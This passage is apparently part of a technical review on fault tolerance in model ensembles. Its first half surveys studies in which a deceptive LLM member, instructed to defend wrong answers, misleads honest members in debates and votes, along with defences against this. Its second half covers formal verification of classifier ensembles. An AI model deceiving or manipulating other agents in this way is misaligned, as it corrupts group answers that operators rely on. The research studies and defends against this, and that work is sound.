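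| Defence | Reading accuracy | Share of the loss restored | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest group, no defence | 92% | | 49.2% |
| One deceiver, no defence | 44% | | 37.9% |
| Vote over subsets | 61% | 35% | |
| Cluster the subsets' answers | 80% | 75% | 50.1% |
| Cluster the texts and discard | 82% | 79% | 50.2% |
| Cluster the texts and label | 55% | 23% | |

The vote over subsets did poorly because each text appears in a majority of the subsets. Three texts form seven non-empty subsets, and each text appears in four of them, so a deceiver that persuades the final model whenever its text is present wins by four votes to three. With any number of texts, the non-empty subsets that contain a given text outnumber the rest by one. Showing the final model one text at a time would limit the deceiver to one vote in three, but the model would then have much less information for each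 vote.

Discarding the smaller cluster works if the deceiver's text differs most from the other two. That was likely here, because the honest models all hinted at the same answer. Honest models that had to work out the answer would disagree more. The method also discards one of the three texts even when all are honest, and if two deceivers made the same false claim, it would probably discard the honest text.

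Other systems try to identify faulty members by their behaviour. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes one that corrects messages during the discussion and excludes suspected members from the final vote. Excluding them from the vote would not be enough on its own, because the other members would already have read their false claims. *MiniRep* (2026) gives an example in which votes are weighted by past performance and three malicious members with good records outvote seven honest ones. Its method therefore checks each new answer as well as each member's record.

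### Discussion compared with a vote

In a debate, every member answers, reads the other answers and revises its own, often over several rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They tested groups of three small models on 100 questions per task and repeated each test five times. The faulty member was Mistral-7B, which was much weaker than the others and had not been told to deceive.

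| Group | Common sense, before and after debate | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |

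The Llama group with one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points through debate. But three Llamas without a weak member lost 3 to 4 points, so Mistral accounts for only about half of the loss. The GPT-4o-mini group lost at most 2.2 points. Most standard errors are between 1 and 4 points, so the extra loss on any one task could be chance, though it appears in all six comparisons.

Debate can lower accuracy far more than this even when no member is faulty. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model scored 48.3% on hard arithmetic problems when each revised its answer alone and 20.7% when they debated. Researchers who measure only the score after a debate with a faulty member would therefore attribute to that member a loss that the debate itself may have caused.

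Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They gave groups of three models 262 hard maths problems over five rounds and varied only the third member, which was a copy of the other two, an honest gpt-oss-120b, or a gpt-oss-120b instructed to defend a wrong answer. The table shows the average accuracy of the unchanged members.

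| Unchanged members | Third member | First answers | Last answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Another copy | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Honest gpt-oss | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Deceptive gpt-oss | 43.7% | 21.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | Another copy | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | Honest gpt-oss | 75.9% | 81.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Deceptive gpt-oss | 76.5% | 74.5% |

In a plain vote, the honest members would have kept their initial answers. The exchange of text therefore halved the accuracy of the Llama models, but lowered gpt-4.1's accuracy by only two points, compared with one point in the group of copies. In a separate test on gpt-4.1, more elaborate arguments from the deceiver made no consistent difference, which suggests that a test can begin with simple wrong answers.

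Even with such a small loss, many of gpt-4.1's answers may have changed. In another comparison, the deceiver was a third copy of gpt-4.1, and the honest members finished with as many right answers as in a clean group. But 78 answers were right only in the clean group and 78 only in the group with a deceiver, about a tenth of the total. Some of these answers would also differ between two clean runs.

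*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise found little harm when most members started with the right answer. On logic puzzles, members that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer in over 97% of cases. Weaker models, however, often deferred to a wrong majority. This fits the contrast between Llama and gpt-4.1, since a deceiver can more easily find or create a wrong majority when honest members are right less than half the time.

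An honest member that runs on a different model may help the group resist the deceiver. Nilayam and colleagues put a deceptive Llama in the Llama group and looked at problems that every honest member had answered correctly at first. By the last round, at least one honest member had switched to a wrong answer on 30.8% of these problems. Replacing one honest Llama with an honest gpt-oss reduced this to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of models, but gpt-oss also seems much better at these problems. The two percentages also cover different problems and different honest members, so they probably exaggerate the benefit.

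### How the connections between members matter

Some groups divide a task among their members instead of having them all answer the same question. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty member into six such systems and tested them on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in chains, where each member passes its work to the next and later members may never see a correct version. It fell by 10.5% in systems where members talk as equals, and by 5.5% where a higher-level member compares several versions of the work.

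Deliberate errors sometimes improved the results. An obvious error could prompt another member to request a correction, which also fixed an older, undetected error. A test that uses obvious errors may therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

Huang and colleagues also tested two defences together. They told every member to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. In a three-member programming chain, one faulty member had lowered the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the defences raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Because the inspector can rewrite every message, a faulty inspector could do more damage than a faulty member.

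### Rerunning the exchange

When ensemble members read each other's answers, removing one member's last answer from saved outputs isn't a valid leave-one-out test, because the other members' answers already reflect what it wrote. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, instead exclude the member from the start and rerun the debate. In one of their groups, two copies of GPT-3.5 debated school-maths problems with a much weaker model and had final accuracies of 77.5% and 78.8%. When the debate was rerun without the weak model, they reached 81.5% and 83.8%. Deleting only the weak model's final vote would have missed this gain of 4 to 5 points, because the other two models' answers would have stayed the same. The gain is uncertain, though, since each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the two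 copies didn't improve on general-knowledge questions.

Reruns are expensive because language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If N members debate for T rounds, the question takes Q tokens and each answer R tokens, the debate uses

N[Q + R(N − 1)(T − 1) + RT] tokens.

With five members, three rounds, a 200-token question and 300-token answers, the full ensemble uses 17,500 tokens per question. Each rerun with four members uses 11,600, so leaving out each member in turn adds 58,000. The analyst can reduce this by reusing the remaining members' first answers, which they wrote before reading each other's.

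When a member is removed from a mixture of agents, only the models that directly or indirectly read its answers have to run again. In the 3-3-1 arrangement, removing a first-layer model means rerunning four models, and removing a second-layer model means rerunning only the final one. Removing each of these six models in turn takes 15 model runs per question. Replacing each one with a faulty model takes 21, because the faulty model has to run too. Removing the final model requires a substitute, and if the final model is faulty, no other member can correct its answer.

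To reduce computation, Cui and colleagues propose asking the members after the debate to disregard one member and answer again. However, that member's text has already shaped the answers that the others gave and read, and asking them to ignore it can't undo that. When Cui and colleagues removed a strong member, the shortcut got the direction of the change in accuracy wrong in three of nine groups. In one of these groups, accuracy was 76.1% with all members and 75.7% when the debate was rerun without the strong member, but the shortcut gave 81.1%.

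Because language models often choose their words partly at random, two runs of the same group can give different answers. The analyst should also rerun the intact group and subtract the switch rate between those runs from the rate measured in the test. As in other replacement tests, a second control replaces the tested member with an honest model. The remaining members should keep their names and order where possible, since *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* found that names and order both strongly affected whether a team leader accepted misleading advice.

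It also helps to save the members' first answers and calculate a plain vote from them. If this vote is as accurate as the discussion when all members are sound, and more accurate when one is faulty, the discussion adds risk without a benefit.

A large voting lead after a discussion isn't evidence that the result would hold if a member were faulty. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than when models reflected alone. The voting limits still apply if a member fails only when it casts its vote after the discussion, but not if it was already faulty while the others were reading its text.

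The group may also fail to answer at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups with some faulty members usually failed because they never reached agreement, and rarely because they agreed on an invalid value. The analyst should count unanswered questions separately from wrong answers, because an operator can pass an unanswered question to a person but may not notice a confident wrong answer.

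## Proving that no input lets a single failure change the answer

The tests so far run an ensemble on a chosen list of inputs. A stronger claim is that no input in a stated region gets a different answer after one member fails. Software called a verifier can sometimes prove such a claim, or refute it by finding an input on which the answer changes.

### Three claims about stability

Suppose a faulty network replaces one of five digit classifiers and the ensemble's answer stays the same on all 10,000 test pictures. This result suggests, at 95% confidence, that the answer would change on at most about 0.03% of similar pictures, but it is weak evidence about unusual ones.

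Stability on one given input is a separate claim from stability on every input, and the margin condition is enough to prove it without a solver. With five members and averaged probabilities, a margin above 0.4 means that no fault in one member can change the answer.

The third claim covers every input in a region, such as all pictures that differ from a given picture of a 7 by at most 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each of the 784 pixels can take about 11 shades, which gives some 10⁸¹⁶ pictures, too many to test. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also distinguishes a test, which covers one input, from a proof, which covers a whole set.

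### How a solver searches for a disagreement

A verifier treats every number inside a network as an unknown and every step of the calculation as a constraint. Most layers only multiply and add, which gives linear equations. These layers usually have a ReLU between them, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU with input x and output y satisfies either x ≤ 0 and y = 0, or x ≥ 0 and y = x.

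The user then adds the opposite of what they hope to prove as a constraint, for example that two ensembles choose different classes. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it reports SAT (satisfiable) and returns the input as a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, it reports UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means the original claim is true.

For example, suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1. The first ensemble's score for A exceeds its score for B by 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.3, and the second ensemble's by x − 0.6. If x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0 and both ensembles pick B. Above 0.5, the first ensemble picks B if x is below 0.65, and the second picks A if x is above 0.6. An input of 0.62 satisfies both conditions, so the answer is SAT. If the user limits x to between 0 and 0.55, neither case has a solution and the answer is UNSAT.

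With n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Solvers avoid most of them by first calculating the range of each ReLU's input. If that range is 0.2 to 0.7 in the region, for instance, only one of the ReLU's two cases is possible. The worst case remains hard, though. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who picks at random among several small changes to the input. They proved that deciding whether such an attacker can fool every classifier in a set often enough is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time as the problem grows.

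### The solver experiment of 2025

Kovács and colleagues applied the solver Marabou to the digit classifiers from their replacement test. They loaded several networks into one problem, where the networks share the 784 pixel values but each has its own variables for everything else. Marabou can't handle softmax, so they removed it and added up the members' raw scores for each class. Averaging the scores instead would not change which class wins.

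Let s_i be the summed score for class i in the first ensemble and s′_i the summed score in the second. The ensembles disagree if there are classes i and j such that

s_i ≥ s_k for every class k, and s′_i < s′_j.

Class i has the highest score in the first ensemble, but some other class scores higher than it in the second. Marabou accepts only non-strict inequalities, so Kovács and colleagues replaced the last condition with s′_i ≤ s′_j − 0.001.

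For each of the five designs, they drew 50 combinations of five sound networks and one faulty network, and gave the solver 1,200 seconds per query. The experiments covered three tasks.

| Task | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | Five sound members | The same, with the faulty network in first place |
| Leave-one-out | Four sound members and the faulty one | The four sound members |
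| Equivalence | Four sound members and the faulty one | The same five |

The leave-one-out task checks whether including the faulty network changes the answer. None of these tasks compares five sound members with four of them, so the experiment doesn't cover the loss of a sound member.

For the three designs without convolutional layers, the solver found a disagreement in most of the failure and leave-one-out queries and proved some of the others stable. For both convolutional designs, every query ran out of memory on machines with 32 GB. The size of the problems is a simpler explanation than the convolutional layers themselves, which Kovács and colleagues suspect are the cause. A 3 × 3 filter has 26 × 26 positions in a 28 × 28 image and needs a ReLU at each one, which makes 676 ReLUs per filter.

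| Design | ReLUs in a failure query | ReLUs in a leave-one-out query | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | Mostly SAT, some UNSAT |
| 32 hidden units | 192 | 160 | Mostly SAT, some UNSAT |
| 64 hidden units | 384 | 320 | Mostly SAT, some UNSAT |
| 16 filters | 64,896 | 54,080 | Out of memory |
| 32 filters | 129,792 | 108,160 | Out of memory |

The linear queries are easy because they have no ReLUs. Each one breaks down into at most 90 linear problems, one for each ordered pair of digits.

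Kovács and colleagues added the equivalence task to test the solver on a query whose right answer is UNSAT. Their variable counts suggest that the task was trivial. A failure query for linear classifiers has 864 variables: 784 pixels, ten scores for each of six networks, and ten sums for each of two ensembles. The equivalence query has 844, enough for five networks and one set of sums. With only one set, the solver had to find a class whose sum is both lower than another class's and at least as high, which is impossible whatever the networks do. An UNSAT result on this task is therefore no evidence of robustness, and it is odd that the solver sometimes crashed on it.

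### Why two different ensembles usually disagree somewhere

Adding the scores of linear classifiers gives another linear classifier, so each linear ensemble acts as a single linear classifier. Its boundary between two digits is flat, like a plane cutting through a room. Two such ensembles agree on every picture only if all their boundaries coincide. Gross and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers whose boundaries lie on either side of one data point. Both classify the point correctly, but one fails if the point moves far enough left and the other if it moves far enough right.

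The same thing happens between real pictures. Suppose both ensembles correctly classify a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8, and the 3 is gradually blended into the 8. If the sound ensemble switches its answer from 3 to 8 when the 8 makes up 47% of the blend, and the ensemble with a faulty member switches at 52%, they disagree on every blend in between. To agree everywhere, they would have to switch at exactly the same point for every such pair of pictures, which separately trained networks won't do by chance. The argument also works for networks with ReLUs, because their scores change continuously.

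When a solver may choose any picture, SAT is the expected answer and no reason for alarm. The UNSAT results are more surprising, and Kovács and colleagues take them as proof that the ensemble is "absolutely robust". They don't state what range of pixel values the solver searched, and a narrow range could explain these results. If the range wasn't narrow, an error in the encoding or the solver is more likely than perfect agreement. The networks are public, so anyone could check in seconds by blending pairs of test pictures. A single clear disagreement within the solver's range would show that the UNSAT answer was wrong.

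A more useful property to prove excludes inputs on which the ensemble is nearly undecided. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proposes such a property for comparing two classifiers, requiring the second to choose the same class as the first only where the first reaches a set confidence level. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, arithmetic alone gives this kind of guarantee. If five members give the top class an average probability above 0.7, the other classes share less than 0.3, so the margin is above 0.4 and replacing any one member cannot change the answer. This holds for any such input, even one that doesn't look like a digit. A solver could prove a lower threshold for a particular faulty network.

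Ensembles that predict a quantity need a different property. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the region. For the crash ensemble, an engineer might ask whether removing one network changes the predicted bending by 1 mm or more for any beam within the permitted range of thicknesses. Unlike agreement on a class, ε-equivalence can hold throughout a region, because it allows small differences in output at every input.

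### Does the experiment prove fault tolerance?

Kovács and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that in many cases the ensemble's prediction stays the same under any single-model failure. Most failure and leave-one-out queries found a disagreement, and each query covers only one faulty network, always in the first position. Even a correct UNSAT answer would not cover a network with damaged weights or the failure of a different member.

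To cover every possible fault, the verifier should leave out the faulty network and let its output take any permitted value. With summed scores, the proof always fails, because a large enough score from the faulty member can overturn any result. With averaged probabilities, the verifier only has to check the sound members. In an ensemble of five, the four sound members' total probability for the winner must exceed their total for each rival by more than 1, for every input in the region. The query is also smaller, since it contains four networks instead of six.

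The proofs also apply to summed scores, whereas the accuracy tests averaged probabilities. The two rules can choose different classes for the same input, so an UNSAT answer for summed scores doesn't guarantee the same result for averaged probabilities. A counterexample is easier to check under averaging, because anyone can run that single image through the ensemble with softmax restored.

A picture that lets a single failure change the answer need not look like a digit. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ ways to fill 784 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and nearly all of them look like static. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the solver constructed its counterexamples artificially. It may not matter to a post office if the ensemble's answer to static depends on one member, but it could matter if an attacker can choose the input.

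A few of the SAT answers were false alarms, in which both ensembles chose the same digit. Kovács and colleagues blame the 0.001 threshold, because the values differed by less than that. But the threshold makes the condition on the second ensemble stricter, so on its own it should cause the solver to miss real disagreements, not report false ones. A more likely cause is the condition on the first ensemble, which allows ties. If 3 and 8 tie there, the solver can count 3 as the winner even though the software picks 8 for both ensembles. Solvers often return points on the edge of a constraint, so such ties may be common. Rounding errors in the solver could have the same effect. Requiring a small gap in the first ensemble too would exclude ties, but the proof would then not cover disagreements smaller than the gap.

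Verification researchers have had similar trouble with precision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the constraints, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with standard software. If that output meets its condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The same procedure would suit an ensemble, as long as the standard software breaks ties the way the deployed ensemble does.

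### Checking members in pairs

Amir and colleagues search only near real pictures and use the results to choose ensemble members. They start from agreement points, inputs that all members classify the same way, and keep only those where the shared answer is correct. Around each one, they consider every picture that differs from it by at most ε per pixel. Two members have a mutual error there if both misclassify the same picture in that region, even if their wrong answers differ.

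The mutual error score of two members is the share of agreement points around which they have a mutual error. A member's uniqueness score is 1 minus the average of its mutual error scores with the other members:

uniqueness of i = 1 − [Σⱼ ME(i, j)]/(M − 1), with j running over the other members.

A member with a low score tends to fail together with the rest. Computing the score requires only queries about two networks at a time, which are much easier than a query about the whole ensemble. Each network tested had a single hidden layer of 30 units. Queries about two networks typically took a few seconds, and only about 1% timed out. Of the queries about all five networks, 35% were unfinished after 24 hours.

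These five networks have only 150 ReLUs in total, fewer than in some of the problems Marabou solved in 20 minutes for Kovács and colleagues, so the number of ReLUs alone doesn't determine how hard a query is. Finding one disagreement among all possible pictures can be quick, but proving that none exists near a given picture means ruling out every case.

In the main test, Amir and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers, put the first five into one ensemble, and picked 200 pictures of a 0 that all ten networks recognised. Each member belongs to four pairs, so it takes part in 4 × 200 = 800 queries for each value of ε. For member 2 at ε = 0.02, the solver found a mutual error in 93 of the 800 queries, which gives a uniqueness score of 1 − 93/800 = 88.38%.

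| Member | Accuracy | Queries with a mutual error, out of 800 | Uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.42% | 74 | 90.75% |
| 2 | 96.55% | 93 | 88.38% |
| 3 | 96.40% | 75 | 90.63% |
| 4 | 96.46% | 63 | 92.13% |
| 5 | 96.29% | 91 | 88.63% |

Member 2, the first candidate for replacement, was the most accurate of the five. The accuracies differ by only 0.26 percentage points, which chance could easily produce on 10,000 pictures, so accuracy gave almost no basis for choosing among these members. But in a second test with pictures of clothing, the two members marked for replacement were the two least accurate in their ensemble.

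Two shortcuts make the scores less exact than they look. The formula counts a query that times out as finding no mutual error. This hardly matters at ε = 0.02, but at ε = 0.04 member 3 had 43 unfinished queries, so its score of 39.38% could be as low as 34%, below member 2's 36.63%. Amir and colleagues also checked only whether each network switches to its second choice for the original picture, so they could miss errors toward any other digit.

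Across both data sets, verification found 49,978 mutual errors in 108,000 queries. The best of three ordinary attack programs, which search by following the slope of the network's outputs, found 27,703. If such a program finds no mutual error, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### Replacing the weakest member

After computing the scores, Amir and colleagues try each spare network in place of a low-scoring member. They choose the spare that has the highest uniqueness score when grouped with the remaining members, and keep it if it beats the old member's score. Each replacement lowers the total number of mutual errors on the chosen pictures, so the process must eventually stop. But because they try only one replacement at a time, they may miss a better combination.

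In the digit test, network 9 scored 97.88% alongside members 1, 3, 4 and 5, so Amir and colleagues replaced member 2 with it. On 200 randomly chosen test pictures, the new ensemble kept the right answer under small pixel changes more often than the old one. Replacing member 5 with network 9 also helped. As a control, they replaced the best members of a second ensemble with a low-scoring network, and that ensemble became less robust. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in each case. On the clothing pictures, two successive replacements brought further gains except in one setting, an exception they attribute to unfinished queries.

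These gains date from 2022 and concern very small networks. They also concern changes to the input, and every member was working as designed.

### What the pair checks imply about a failed member

The same queries can still prove that a majority vote stays correct when any single member fails. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and the ten pair queries for a given picture prove that no two members have a mutual error in the region around it. Then at most one member is wrong on any picture in that region. If another member fails arbitrarily, at most two votes are wrong and at least three are right, so the vote stays correct.

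The published counts show roughly how often this would have worked. Checking ten pairs on 200 pictures takes 2,000 queries for each ensemble and value of ε. Each mutual error or unfinished query rules out at most one picture.

| Ensemble | Largest change per pixel | Queries with a mutual error | Pictures on which the vote survives any single fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 14 | At least 186 of 200 |
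| First | 0.02 | 198 | At least 1 of 200 |
| Second | 0.01 | 1 | At least 199 of 200 |
| Second | 0.02 | 47 | At least 153 of 200 |

The true numbers may be higher, because several mutual errors can occur around one picture. The second-choice shortcut could make the reported numbers too high, so a real guarantee would require repeating the queries with all ten digits. The pictures were also easy, and Amir and colleagues averaged their members' outputs rather than counting votes. Still, the calculation suggests that an operator can prove tolerance to a failed member without giving the solver a whole ensemble.

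### What sizes are feasible in 2026

The first networks to be compared exactly were very small. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* mentions an earlier method that compared two digit classifiers with 84 ReLUs in total. By 2025, Kovács and colleagues could get answers with 384 ReLUs but not with 54,080.

Newer verifiers run on graphics processors and rely more on computing ranges of possible outputs than on listing cases. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower limits for the output over the whole region, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the limits are too loose to decide. It supports convolutional networks and transformers, and the competition's problems include VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. This suggests that newer verifiers may be able to handle the convolutional ensembles that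 were too hard for Marabou, but no competition result shows this directly, and tools may be able to prove little about a network even if the competition includes it. The competition's specification language now allows statements about several networks at once, so researchers no longer have to merge two ensembles by hand before comparing them.

In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived limits on softmax's output that a verifier can use, so softmax is no longer an obstacle either. They applied these limits to five-member ensembles for digits and small photographs, calculating how bad the averaged probabilities could become if every pixel changed by up to 2, 3 or 4 of 256 shades. This took about 92 to 96 seconds per picture on one processor. The same limits could bound the combined lead of the four sound members,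 as a proof against any single fault requires.

For larger members, a statistical guarantee is more practical. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, used randomised smoothing on ensembles of five networks, including ResNet-110, a 110-layer design for small photographs. The method adds random noise to the input many times and takes the ensemble's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above 1/2, then no change to the input smaller than

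R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, the best ensemble of ResNet-110 networks was correct and provably stable against changes of up to 0.5 on 51% of the photographs, compared with 37% for a single network.

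This guarantee covers changes to the input while all members work, but the margin condition can extend it to a failed member. The operator counts only the noisy copies on which a class wins by a margin above 2/M. No single fault can change the answer on those copies, so the formula also holds for the damaged ensemble. For example, if a class wins by more than 2/M on 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25, p is at least 0.89 at 99.9% confidence and R is about 0.31. The smoothed answer then stays the same under any input change up to that size, even combined with any fault in one member. This method requires running the ensemble thousands of times for each input.

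This works only if the combination rule limits each member's influence. Sadig and colleagues describe one of their rules as the geometric median, which limits the pull of an extreme member. But in their analysis of computing requirements, they describe the same rule as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That is a geometric mean, which lets one faulty member rule out a class, so anyone who adopts the method should first check which rule the code uses.
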